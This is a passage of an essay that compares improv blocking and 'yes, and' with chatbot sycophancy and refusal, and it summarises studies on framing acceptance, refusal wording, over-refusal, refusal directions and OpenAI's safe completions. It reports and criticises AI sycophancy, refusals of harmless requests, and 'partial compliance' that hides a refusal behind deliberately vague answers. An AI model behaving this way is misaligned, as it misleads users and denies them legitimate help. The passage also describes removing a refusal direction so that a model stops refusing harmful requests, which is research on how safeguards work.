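| Model | Advice, compared with people | Posters at fault, compared with people | Unsupported assumptions | Both sides of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
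| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +27 | +26 | 82% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +16 | −21 | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | +34 | +34 | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | +22 | +41 | 95% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | +30 | +35 | 82% | 80% |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | +34 | +38 | 89% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | +40 | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | +33 | +48 | 89% | 92% |
| Mistral Small 24B | +36 | +41 | 89% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +30 | +50 | 94% | 92% |
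| DeepSeek-V3 | +20 | +40 | 79% | 70% |
| Average | +28 | +34 | 86% | 76% |

The pairs of opposing accounts are the most informative part of the test. A model that accepts one person's account of a quarrel may have judged it correctly, but if it also accepts the opposing account, it is probably siding with whoever is typing. The results on unsupported assumptions are harder to interpret, because Cheng and colleagues had no human replies to compare them with. GPT-5, which OpenAI had tried to make less sycophantic, did fairly well on the requests for advice but worst of all on the unsupported assumptions.

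People accepted the framing in most of their replies to requests for advice, so a chatbot that challenged every premise would also be strange. Someone who asks how to make friends after having a baby usually just wants suggestions.

### The same model in the developer interface and the app

Most researchers test models through a developer interface, but most people use an app or website, where the company may add hidden instructions. Klem and Peters (2026) compared the two in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They gave four models the same 1,000 posts by people the forum had judged at fault, once through the developer interface and three times through the consumer website, and used the same judge as Cheng and colleagues.

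| Model | Framing accepted, developer interface | Framing accepted, consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62% | 63% |

ChatGPT's increase was very large and almost the same in all three rounds, but Gemini accepted the framing slightly less often on its website, and DeepSeek barely changed. The instructions that companies add to make their products warmer could have caused the increase, but Klem and Peters couldn't see those instructions and don't claim to know the cause.

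It is hard to say whether these newer models are more accepting than people. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) had the same judge score the forum's own replies to all 2,000 posts, and those replies accepted the framing 65% of the time. By that measure, only the ChatGPT website was clearly more accepting than people. But in the ELEPHANT results, Qwen was 50 points above people on these posts, which is possible only if people's rate there was 50% or lower. The two papers' human baselines therefore differ by at least 15 points.

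The judge is also unreliable. When Klem and Peters had two people check 100 replies, one classified 31% as accepting the framing and the other 36%, but GPT-4o classified 53% that way. The two people agreed with each other on 83 of the replies, so the task wasn't too vague to judge. Cheng and colleagues had found much better agreement between people and the judge in their own check. The newer models may disagree more politely, and the judge may miss it. The true rates are therefore probably lower than the published ones. Comparisons between a model's two interfaces are safer, provided the judge makes similar mistakes on both.

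### Do human ratings teach models to accept premises?

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that chatbots learn it from people's ratings, and there is some evidence for this. Yang and colleagues cite work by Mrinank Sharma and others showing that people often prefer a well-written sycophantic reply, and that models trained to predict people's choices often score such replies higher. Cheng and colleagues looked at collections of paired replies that developers use for this kind of training. In pairs answering requests for advice, 38% of the preferred replies comforted the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The preferred replies were also more often indirect.

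However, they found no significant difference for framing. The preferred replies to requests for advice accepted the user's framing 18% of the time, and the rejected ones 19%. In a larger sample from another collection, both figures were 55%. If raters don't favour replies that accept the framing, their choices probably aren't teaching models to accept it.

Yang and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by measuring models at each stage of training. Developers usually train a model first to predict text (pre-training), then on example requests paired with good replies (instruction tuning), and then on people's preferences. Yang and colleagues used SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers had released a copy from every stage.

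After pre-training alone, the three models accepted the framing in 80% to 86% of their replies to the requests for advice. Many of those replies were incoherent, and every model accepted the framing in more than 90% of its coherent ones. Instruction tuning raised the overall rates to 90% to 96%. Preference training then raised SmolLM3's rate by three points, left Tülu's almost unchanged and lowered OLMo's by eight.

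The models comforted the user in 22% to 30% of replies after pre-training and in 65% to 84% after instruction tuning. So they seem to learn to comfort users mainly from example replies, but they tend to accept premises even before they are trained to hold a conversation.

The difference between the two behaviours was even clearer in OLMo. On the posts by people at fault, preference training raised the share of replies that comforted the poster from 74% to 88%, but cut the share that accepted the poster's framing from 88% to 71%. A chatbot can evidently become warmer and more willing to question a premise at the same time.

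Some evidence still points to human ratings as a cause. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy in each model, and preferred replies matched it slightly more closely than rejected ones did. Preference training also made Tülu agree with users' stated opinions seven percentage points more often. Human ratings could have had an indirect effect too, because chatbots that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example replies used in instruction tuning. This indirect effect would explain the comforting better than the framing, which was already present after pre-training. All three models are small, though, and the largest commercial ones may learn differently.

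For framing, a simpler explanation seems more likely. Most questions have true presuppositions, and most answers take them for granted, so a model that predicts text will learn to do the same, even without any flattery. Yang and colleagues didn't test this idea, but it fits the high rates after pre-training. It also suggests that changing how people rate replies won't be enough to fix the problem. Cheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model to prefer replies that challenged the framing in cases where people had, and this barely helped.

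### When to accept a doubtful premise

Making a chatbot question more assumptions can make its answers worse. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) tests several methods for catching false assumptions in general and medical questions. The methods that caught more of them also gave worse answers to questions whose assumptions were true, mostly because the fact-checking step rejected assumptions it simply couldn't verify. With a realistic mix of questions, overall accuracy fell.

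Suppose, for illustration, that five questions in a hundred have false presuppositions. A checker that catches all five but wrongly challenges a tenth of the others will fix at most five answers and spoil nine or ten. This counts all errors equally, but wrongly doubting that somebody has a dog wastes a few seconds, while wrongly accepting that a user's sister is cured could put her in hospital. A chatbot should therefore question a premise more readily when wrongly accepting it would do serious harm.

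Telling a model to use its judgement doesn't reliably produce this. Cheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to accept users' framing less, where appropriate. It then accepted almost none of the framing in the requests for advice, putting its rate 58 percentage points below people's, but accepted 98% of the unsupported assumptions. Asking the model for two opposite perspectives worked better, but a user who is upset may not want a debate. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models could ask for more context, such as the qualifications of someone who feels sure of getting a job, though they add that asking every time would be tiresome.

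Sometimes a chatbot should accept a premise that it knows is false. A novelist might ask how a character would persuade her sister to give up her pills, and in the novel the sister can be cured if the plot requires it. The novelist and the chatbot are then pretending together, as actors do. A history student might ask how France would choose a king if it had one. Mathematicians prove that the square root of two isn't a fraction by assuming that it is and deriving a contradiction, and a chatbot that objected to that assumption couldn't help check the proof.

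In all these cases the user knows that the premise is an assumption, unlike Peter in the question about the king's age, who doesn't know that he is assuming anything. Words such as "suppose" and "in my story" signal that the premise isn't a claim of fact, roughly as the curtain in a theatre signals that what follows is a play. A chatbot can then reason from the premise without confirming it, as long as it makes clear that its answer depends on the premise.

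Calling a question hypothetical doesn't make every answer safe, because people can act on the answer. If the user had written, "Suppose my sister were cured. How would she come off her medication?", a chatbot could reply that her doctor would first confirm she no longer needed it and might then lower the dose in stages. If the user then wrote, "Great, I'll tell her to stop tonight", the user would be treating the cure as real, and the chatbot should ask who said she was cured.

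## Blocking on stage and refusal by chatbots

A chatbot that asks who said the sister was cured has stopped accepting the user's premise, but it is still trying to help. Replying only "I can't give medical advice" would be much closer to what improvisers call a block. Improv teachers distinguish several kinds of block, and chatbots have a version of each.

### Kinds of blocking

Denial is the most obvious kind of blocking. In Hoopla Impro's example, the first player is delighted that the second has made it to the wedding, and the second replies that they are both single and at the pub.

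A player can also ignore an offer without contradicting it. For example, one player suggests a trip to the cinema, where there will be a fancy-dress party, and the other says how good it is to see him after so long. According to the glossary, the second player may not have been listening, may have thought the offer wasn't good enough, or may unconsciously support some players more than others.

Cancelling undoes something the players have already established. For example, two characters have accidentally killed the king's dog and expect to be beheaded, but then somebody says "Woof". The dog is alive, so the characters have nothing left to fear.

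Teachers use the word "wimping" for a fault that leaves the premise intact. The Canadian Improv Games define it as accepting an offer without adding anything new. Another list, *glossary of terms*, describes it as accepting an offer but failing to act on it. Suppose one player shouts that a man-eating dog is coming. A partner who says "Yes, it's a big one" and stays where he is has wimped by either definition. If he says "Yes, it ate my uncle" and still doesn't move, he has wimped only by the second, because he has added something but hasn't acted.

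A chatbot denies an offer when it tells a user with a real problem that the problem doesn't exist. It ignores one when it replies "I can't help with that" and says nothing about what the user wrote. It cancels one when it plans a week of meals around a user's nut allergy and then suggests peanut noodles for Friday. It wimps when it says the user's situation sounds difficult and that it would be happy to help, but then doesn't help.

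### Why performers block

Johnstone thinks performers block mostly out of fear. Beginners would rather talk than act, because talking feels safer, and they reject each other's ideas while trying to think of good ones of their own. In one scene, a student cries out that his trousers are on back to front. When his partner offers to take them off, he shouts "No!" and the scene immediately fails. Johnstone thinks the student refused because he didn't want to mime losing his trousers and then have to act embarrassed.

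Johnstone says that people who play high-status characters tend to block any action they can't control, because they fear being humiliated in front of the audience. CIG similarly treats blocking as a possible sign that a player is trying to decide the scene's outcome alone.

Johnstone also calls blocking a form of aggression and supports this with two observations. When he tells two students to say "I love you" to each other during a scene, they almost always accept each other's ideas. When he orders actors to block each other, their morale holds up better than when they block unprompted, because they don't take it personally. Fear could explain the first observation just as well, since students who know where a scene is going have less to be afraid of. The second shows that being blocked feels hostile, which can be true even if the person blocking is only nervous.

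If one actor asks "Your name Smith?" and the other says "No!", the audience laughs because it enjoys seeing an actor frustrated. Johnstone warns that this laughter can train performers to block, although the same audience will soon be bored by a scene in which nothing happens.

Audience laughter can reward an improviser for blocking, much as raters can reward a chatbot for refusing in the wrong cases. Fear and status, which can also lead improvisers to block, are poor explanations of why a chatbot refuses.

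A larger difference is that the events on stage are fictional. Johnstone says that people go to the theatre to watch others say "yes" where they would say "no". People will pay to see Grannie's wheelchair race towards a cliff on stage, though nobody wants to see it in real life. He thinks most of us are highly skilled at preventing such events, and that an improv teacher's job is to reverse that skill. A chatbot needs to keep it, because many of its users are asking about real dangers.

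### Saying "no" in character

Suppose a player points two fingers at his partner and shouts "Stick 'em up!" If she answers "That's not a gun", she has blocked him. If she throws her hands in the air and cries "No, don't shoot!", she has accepted the gun, the danger and his power over her, and has also done what he asked. She could instead keep her hands down and say "You'll have to shoot me", which refuses his request but still accepts that he has a gun.

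Carrane (2025), an improv teacher, complains in *3 Improv Rules I'd Like to Change in 2026* that students often miss this distinction. In his example, a brother and sister are in a bar, and she offers to buy him a beer. He is a recovering alcoholic, so he says no and tells her he hasn't had a drink in 15 years. The performers still agree that their characters are siblings in a bar, and the refusal has told the audience something about the brother.

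Will Hines, the teacher who tried playing scenes with an improv bot, compares saying "no" to braking on a bicycle. *Is It OK to Say 'No' In an Improv Scene?*, a page on Carrane's website, reprints the passage from his book. In his example, a stranger on a bus suggests robbing a bank, and a sensible character would say no. Hines says the performer should refuse gently, keep talking, and stay open to being persuaded. A reader comments that a "no" still needs an "and", such as a reason or a remark about the person asking.

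Hines adds the condition that the character, not the performer, must be the one refusing. A performer who says "no" because he is scared of committing to the scene is blocking, like the student with the trousers. This is good advice for the performer, who knows whether he is scared, but his partner hears the same "no" either way. People judging a chatbot's refusal are in the partner's position, so it is more useful for them to look at what the reply does.

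### Four ways to answer

A reply can accept or deny the premise and grant or decline the request, which gives four combinations. The stage lines in the table below respond to the offer "Stick 'em up!" The chatbot's replies respond to a user who writes that her neighbour has stolen her parcel, mentions that the tracking page still shows it at the depot, and asks for a fake police letter to frighten him into giving it back.

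| | Request granted | Request declined |
|---|---|---|
| Premise accepted, on stage | "Don't shoot! The money's in my back pocket." (Hands up) | "You'll have to shoot me." (Hands down) |
| Premise accepted, chatbot | "Dear Sir, officers will arrest you on Friday unless you return the parcel." | "It's maddening to have a parcel stolen. I won't fake a police letter, but I can help you write to him yourself." |
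| Premise denied, on stage | "Those are your fingers, but if it makes you happy." (Hands up) | "That's not a gun." (Hands down) |
| Premise denied, chatbot | "Your parcel is still at the depot, so he can't have it. Here's the police letter anyway." | "I won't fake a police letter, and you shouldn't need one. Your parcel is still at the depot, so let's find out how you can collect it." |

The most helpful reply to this user denies her premise and declines her request. On stage, a reply that does both is the rudest line in the table. The chatbot's reply is helpful because the parcel is at the depot and her goal is to get the parcel.

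If the tracking page had shown that the neighbour signed for the parcel, the chatbot would have no reason to doubt her. It should still refuse to forge a police letter, but it could do so without questioning the theft, just as the brother in the bar turns down the beer without questioning that he has a sister.

When a request is harmless, correcting its premise and still granting it is often the right answer. Suppose a father asks a chatbot for a card for his daughter, who has failed a maths exam, and wants it to mention that Einstein failed maths too. Einstein was good at maths at school. The chatbot can tell him this and then write an encouraging card that doesn't mention Einstein.

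A bare "I can't help with that" doesn't fit anywhere in the table, because it neither accepts nor denies the premise.

### Teachers who distrust the rules

Some improvisers think teachers overemphasize "yes, and". The theatre publication Sardines Magazine calls it oversimplified to treat every "no" as a block. A post by the Denver theatre RISE Comedy (2012) describes how its writer thought any "no" was a denial until a friend with years of experience told him that "sometimes you have to say no".

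Mick Napier, who founded the Annoyance Theatre in Chicago, objects to the rules more generally. In his book *Improvise*, he argues that performers can follow every rule and still produce a bad scene, according to Humor That Works' *6 Improv Life Lessons from Mick Napier's Improvise*. Students often ask him whether they need to learn the rules before they can break them, and he answers no in a quote on the improv blog People and Chairs. He tells performers to do something, because that matters far more than what they do, and he thinks a clear choice is the best support they can give a partner.

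Napier complains that rules make people hesitate, but this is not a defence of blocking. A performer who denies the premise to avoid committing himself is doing exactly what Napier dislikes. The blogger at People and Chairs had this hesitation after about two years of learning improv, and would think of a reason not to do something whenever they started to do it in a scene. A rule against blocking can evidently stop the action, just as blocking does. *The Rules* (2010), a post by another teacher who sympathises with Napier, suggests treating the rules as tools to use when the scene calls for them.

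The Upright Citizens Brigade, an American improv company, takes nearly the opposite view of teaching. Its manual contains many prohibitions, including on talking about the past, the future, or people who aren't in the scene. It allows performers to break the rules sometimes but generally discourages it. Ian Roberts, who co-wrote the manual, has said that students need rules they can practise, and that these rules let inspiration come out. He firmly opposes teachers who tell students to stop thinking and be free.

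Carrane would drop the rule about absent people. In one of his exercises, four old friends drive to a funeral, and one confesses to an affair with the person who died. Although the confession is about someone absent, the scene is about the four friends in the car. So teachers disagree about how many rules to have and how strictly to apply them, which is a separate question from whether a performer may undo what a partner has established.

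A few do recommend rejecting some offers outright. A list of rules from the Australian company Laugh Masters tells players to reject crude offers, and to reject traumatic ones unless they are prepared to do the victims justice. This is the nearest thing in these teachers' advice to a chatbot's safety policy, since it depends on the content of the offer and not on what refusing does to the scene. (A performer can also stop a scene by stepping out of character, which is a separate skill.)

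Blocking can also be the point of a scene. In Johnstone's game "Two Places", one character waits at a bus stop while the other insists that they are in his living room. In another scene, a helicopter pilot as deluded as Don Quixote might order "Periscope down", and his assistant would have to correct him. The correction blocks the pilot's line, but it supports the scene because both performers have agreed that the pilot is deluded.

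### How 16 models refuse

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, examined how chatbots word their refusals. They sent 200 harmful messages to 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and several older ones, and collected 3,200 replies. The messages covered 14 categories of harm, from violent crime to specialised advice.

They coded the replies in three layers:

- The first layer records whether the model did all, part or none of what the user asked. It goes by what the model did, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or the reverse.
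- The second layer records the reason for a refusal. The model might give no reason, or it might cite its own inability, its developer's rules, or the harm or wrongness of the request.
- The third layer records the wording, such as whether the refusal is explicit and whether it comes with an apology, a hedge, criticism or an alternative.

Two of the researchers coded 100 replies by hand and agreed almost perfectly. They then had GPT-5.5 code the whole set.

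The models refused in 77% of cases and complied fully or partly in 21%. A safety filter blocked the remaining 2%. The refusal rate was 95% for violent crimes and 47% for specialised advice. The table shows what the refusals were like.

| Feature | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| Explicit | 90% |
| Implied | 10% |
| Hedged | 0% |
| Opens with an explanation that delays the "no" | 3% |
| Reason: harmful or wrong | 70% |
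| No reason | 23% |
| Reason: the developer's rules | 6% |
| Reason: inability | 1% |
| Mentions other help or another topic | 55% |
| Provides other help in the same reply | 39% |

The models differed a lot in the reasons they gave. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was between 0% and 4%.

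Li and colleagues also found that models often moralised. They counted a reply as taking a "negative stance" if it called the request wrong, for example by describing it as unethical or toxic. Models did this least in reply to messages about suicide and self-harm, but the rate was still about 40%. This is the most worrying result in the study, because people who are thinking of hurting themselves often feel ashamed already, and under clinical guidance, staff should not judge them.

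Some sympathetic refusals could also seem judgemental. When one message asked for a tutorial on paralysing somebody with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and urged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. Improvisers would say that this reply "endows" the user, which means giving a partner's character an attribute. An improviser can enjoy being endowed with violent urges on stage, but a chatbot user may feel accused. Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of concern can be as judgemental as open criticism. However, they analysed only the replies, not users' reactions, and somebody who does have violent urges might welcome the suggestion.

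The broad pattern seems reliable, since a second round with 262 messages and 13 of the models gave very similar results. Some individual features are harder to measure. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human coders on 91% of replies when judging negative stance, but on only 81% when judging whether the model had recommended something as morally better than what the user asked for.

### How people refuse

People rarely turn each other down bluntly. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of ordinary talk in detail, find that people usually delay a refusal and explain it. Somebody who can't come to dinner on Saturday might never say "no", only "Oh, that's so kind, I'd have loved to, but my parents are visiting."

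Linguists explain this with Goffman's idea of face. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson divided it into positive face, a person's wish for others to value them, and negative face, the wish to act without interference. A refusal threatens both, because it rejects what the other person hoped for and gets in the way of their plans. Apologies and explanations reduce the damage, but often leave the person refusing somewhat worse off.

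The reason given for a refusal also determines who takes the blame. A guest declining an invitation can say that she can't come, which makes the difficulty hers; that her employer won't allow it, which blames the employer; or that it was wrong to ask, which blames the host. Carrane's sober brother gives the kindest type of reason, because his refusal is about his own history and implies nothing bad about his sister. Most of the models' refusals in the study were of the third type, which blames the person asking.

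Li and colleagues conclude that models protect their own image as moral authorities at the user's expense. Their comparison with people is weaker than this suggests, because they took the human side from earlier research and didn't collect human replies to the same 200 messages. Much of that research is about everyday requests and invitations. People probably wouldn't express the same regret when refusing to tell a stranger how to paralyse somebody with a knife.

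Many of the excuses people use to refuse requests, such as having parents visiting on Saturday, would be lies if a chatbot gave them. If a chatbot says it can't write a fake police letter when it could, it spares the user's feelings by misleading her. Saying "I won't" or giving a true reason is more honest.

### Refusing harmless requests

A refusal damages cooperation most when nothing is wrong with the request. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tested for such refusals by asking models to repeat Wikipedia text about 421 social issues. The text was neutral and already public, so the models had little reason to refuse. In the summer of 2025, refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, and GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic.

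Those averages are low, but the refusals were concentrated in certain subjects. DeepSeek often refused to repeat text on topics that are sensitive in China. GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September. Neither change was publicly announced. Someone reading about one of those subjects would have found the chatbot far less cooperative than the average suggests. Developers have since replaced these models, and repeating an encyclopedia is an unusual request, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current chatbots refuse ordinary questions.

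More recent work has found a different kind of over-refusal. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pattison and others on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people get around a rule whether the rule is just, unjust or absurd. A resident whose building forbids drying socks on the balcony might get the same refusal as somebody trying to evade a fire regulation. The model accepts the premise that there is a rule without assessing whether the rule deserves obedience.

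It may be hard to remove mistaken refusals without losing the good ones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of three small open models. At each step, this activity is a long list of numbers, x. They averaged these lists over 32 messages the model should decline and over 32 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a standard length, is a "refusal direction", r. They then replaced x with x + αr as the model wrote its reply. The larger they made α, the more often the model refused.

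They found 11 such directions, each from a different set of messages. Some sets contained unsafe requests, others contained requests too vague to answer, and one contained harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The directions were clearly different from each other, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Different directions also produced different styles of refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details.

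However, they all had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless messages rose together until the model was refusing almost everything. When the researchers removed the safety direction instead, the model almost stopped refusing harmless messages, but it also stopped refusing many harmful ones.

Training can adjust a model more finely than adding one list of numbers to another, so developers may not face such a stark trade-off. The result does suggest that how a model refuses is partly separate from how often it refuses, so a developer could make refusals less preachy without making the model more willing to help with crimes.

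### When a firm refusal is right

A chatbot should firmly refuse the request about the knife. If it hedges, or says it isn't sure it should help, it suggests that a better argument might change the answer. People often delay a refusal partly to give the other person a chance to withdraw the request or ask for something smaller. Someone planning an attack could use that chance to reword the request.

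Hines's advice would be dangerous for a chatbot refusing a harmful request. He wants the character on the bus to stay persuadable, and he reassures performers that if the scene needs them to say yes, the offer will come again. This works for an imaginary bank robbery, but a malicious user will also repeat the request, and a chatbot that gives in on the fifth attempt has failed as badly as one that gives in on the first.

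A firm refusal doesn't need to moralise. A man who wants to paralyse somebody already knows that other people think it's wrong, so a lecture is unlikely to stop him. The chatbot can't see who is typing, and some of the people it refuses will be nurses or crime writers who put a question badly and would be insulted by a lecture. The chatbot can say "I won't explain how to injure someone like that", which is just as clear and criticises the act without judging the person.

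How much a chatbot should explain a refusal depends on how likely the request is to have an innocent purpose. The knife request needs very little explanation. For specialised advice, where the models refused about half the time, a reason is much more useful because the user can correct a misunderstanding or supply a missing fact. Users also tend to prefer refusals that come with an alternative. If the person who asked about the knife turns out to be writing a thriller, the chatbot can write the stabbing from the victim's point of view without including instructions.

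## Redirecting an offer without rejecting the partner

Improvisers can redirect an offer by continuing to work with their partner while changing where the offer leads. This is useful when a partner's line would take the scene somewhere dull or unpleasant. Similarly, if a user asks a chatbot for a stabbing scene in a thriller, and the request would lead to instructions for paralysing somebody, the chatbot can still help by writing the scene from the victim's point of view and leaving out the instructions.

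### Four ways to redirect a scene

Suppose a player comes on as a farmer and says, "Fetch the sack. I'm drowning the kittens tonight." His partner thinks the audience will hate this and doesn't want to play it. Replying "What kittens?" would block the offer, but she has several better replies.

She can give the line a new reason. If she hands him the sack and says, "You tell me that every spring, and then you carry them to your sister's in it", the farmer becomes a soft-hearted man too proud to admit it. The actors who performed with chatbots did something similar when they justified the chatbots' strange lines.

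She can also add a fact that changes what the line means. If she replies, "In what? The river's been dry since June," the farmer still wants to drown the kittens but can't, and the scene is now about a drought.

An improviser can also answer the feeling instead of the claim. Replying "You've been like this ever since the old cat died" treats the threat as grief, and the two characters can then talk about the old cat.

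Finally, she can say "no, but", as in "No, but the vicar has mice, so I'll take them to him in the morning." She refuses the request outright and gives the farmer something else to respond to.

All these replies accept that he is a farmer with unwanted kittens. But he can still announce that he'll use the well, because a redirection is itself an offer and works only if the partner takes it up.

### The same techniques with a harmful request

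Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "My flatmate has put a tracker on my phone. Help me get into her email so I can prove it." The chatbot can't tell whether there is a tracker. Breaking into the email account would probably be illegal, and it would wrong the flatmate if the user is mistaken.

The user wants the email because they want proof, and the chatbot can use that reason to suggest a different task by saying, "If you're looking for proof, your own phone is the best place to start." It can add, for example, that phones often share their location through a family account or a map app, and that people forget they switched this on. That suggests an innocent explanation without insisting on it. A player on stage can make the river dry just by saying so, but a chatbot has to find a fact that is already true.

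The chatbot can respond to the user's fear by saying that this sounds frightening and asking whether the user feels safe at home tonight. If it says nothing else, the user will probably ask about the email again. A "No, but" reply is the clearest: "I won't help you get into her email, but I can show you how to check your phone for tracking apps." The best reply probably combines several of these approaches. It might acknowledge the fear in a sentence, refuse to help with the email, and then immediately offer to help check the phone.

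A chatbot could also reply with a general paragraph about how email companies protect accounts with passwords and recovery addresses. This sounds like an answer, but it wouldn't help the user break into an account, and the chatbot never says it is refusing. Users seem to like these replies.

### Which refusals people prefer

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denial in two studies, one on requests a chatbot technically couldn't fulfil and one on requests its policies forbade. The baseline style was a brief denial with no reason, and the others were factual, diverting and opinionated. Participants found the baseline more frustrating than the other styles, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style.

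Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger experiment with 480 people in the United States, who rated 3,840 replies between them. Each question looked harmless, and participants were told to imagine a motive for asking it. For example, somebody asking how to make fire without matches might be preparing for a camping trip, or might be planning a crime in a remote area and want to burn the evidence. The participants then read a reply written in advance and rated it on seven-point scales. The replies followed five strategies:

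| Strategy | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines briefly, with no reason |
| Explanation | Declines and gives a reason |
| Redirection | Declines openly and offers related information |
| Partial compliance | Gives vague, general information and never mentions declining |
| Full compliance | Answers the question completely |

All four kinds of refusal scored worse than full compliance. Of the four, direct refusal scored lowest and partial compliance highest, with explanation and open redirection in between. Partial compliance lowered the positive ratings less than half as much as direct refusal did. The ratings depended mostly on whether the reply matched what the participant had expected, and the imagined motive made almost no difference by itself.

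Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on writing thoughtful refusals, and they recommend partial compliance. There are two problems with this.

Participants also preferred full compliance when their imagined motive was malicious, and refusals annoyed them more when they were playing somebody with bad intentions. A person who wants to burn evidence would naturally want the instructions, so users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a chatbot should have answered. The participants were also only pretending to have these motives, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't check how well they kept up the pretence.

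The second problem is that partial compliance hides the refusal. Zheng and colleagues define it as appearing cooperative while being "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". Participants rated it positively for transparency, so they apparently thought a reply that concealed its refusal was more open than one that stated it.

The experiment also can't show why people liked partial compliance. Unlike open redirection, it gave them general information about the question itself, without an explicit refusal. People may have just wanted the information. None of the five strategies combined general information with a statement of what was missing.

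Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models rarely used partial compliance. Six reward models, which developers use to score replies during training, often ranked it last among the refusals. The researchers see this as a mismatch between training and what users want. If concealment is a fault, though, the low scores may be partly deserved.

### Is a hidden redirection honest?

Improvisers rarely announce a redirection. The farmer's partner mentions the dry river without explaining that she dislikes the kitten idea, and he may never realise she was steering him. She hasn't deceived him about anything real. He knows she made up the river, and by walking on stage he agreed to let other people change his ideas.

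A chatbot user hasn't agreed to be redirected and may act on the reply. One question in Zheng and colleagues' experiment asked what to do about a wild animal in a suburb. A user with a bear next to their bins might be told only that animals behave in different ways and that caution is wise. This is almost no help, and the user doesn't know that the chatbot held anything back. They might stop looking, although a quick search would have found proper advice.

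There are some arguments for hiding a refusal. Zheng and colleagues point out that people use similar tactics to be polite when a blunt refusal would strain a relationship. A developer might add that an attacker can learn from an open refusal exactly what to reword. But someone trying to break into an email account will soon notice that a paragraph about passwords doesn't help, and the people most likely to be fooled are those who trusted the answer.

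Every answer leaves something out, and a chatbot doesn't need to list everything it omitted from a pancake recipe. An omission becomes misleading when the chatbot deliberately gives a worse answer but encourages the user to believe it is the best it can give. One sentence is usually enough to prevent this, such as "I'm leaving out ways of getting into somebody else's account." The chatbot can still be warm and helpful about everything else.

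### OpenAI's safe completions

OpenAI adopted a form of partial answer in GPT-5, released in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem this was meant to fix. The researchers asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the exact specifications of a circuit that would ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance. When the question sounded technical, o3 gave complete specifications. When they asked for the same information in words that sounded more like a plan, it replied only that it couldn't help. The model had learned to judge the user's intent from the wording, which anyone can change.

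Safe-completion training judges the reply instead. It teaches the model to choose between three kinds of response: a full answer to a harmless question, general guidance where the details would be dangerous, and a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives. A scoring model then gives each reply a number from 0 to 1 for safety, s, and another for helpfulness, h. The reward is

r = h × s

A helpful but seriously dangerous answer has a safety score of s = 0, so it earns nothing. A perfectly safe but curt refusal might score only 0.1 for helpfulness and earn 0.1, while an equally safe refusal with useful alternatives might earn 0.6. The model therefore learns to offer alternatives. One weakness of multiplying the two scores is that a very helpful answer that breaks the rules slightly, with s = 0.5, could earn 0.5, more than the curt refusal.

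GPT-5's reply to the question about the circuit is a good example of open redirection. It lists the details it won't provide, says they could enable harm, and directs anyone working on a licensed display to fire regulations and the manufacturer's data. It also offers to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier. On stage, this reply would be a "no, but". The definition of general guidance, the middle kind of response, doesn't explicitly require the model to mention what it left out, so a reply could meet it and still hide the omission.

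To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, although those models differ in many other ways. Three to five people judged both replies to each of 2,000 real user messages, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Replies judged safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
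|---|---|---|
| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5, safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers also tended to prefer the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together. This suggests that people can like a partial answer that is open about its limits, although the reviewers were comparing replies to other people's questions.

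Automated grading showed similar improvements on about 9,000 messages. The helpfulness scores need some caution because a bare refusal automatically received the lowest mark. This partly explains why safe completions gained more than a point out of four on malicious requests.

The remaining mistakes were usually less serious. On 620 messages related to biological weapons, graders judged 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the controlled comparison, however, the safe-completion version was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with crime. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor. That would fit a reward that can rank a slightly unsafe answer above a curt refusal, but it doesn't prove that the reward caused the failures.

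SafeSteer, a 2025 method, changes a model's internal activity as it writes so that it produces safe content on the subject. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to keep the refusal visible and add an explanation and constructive alternatives. Even an open refusal with alternatives may upset somebody who is already distressed. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a paper on chatbots and mental health support, treats a refusal as an experience that develops over a conversation rather than as a single reply.

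### When courtesy counts as sycophancy

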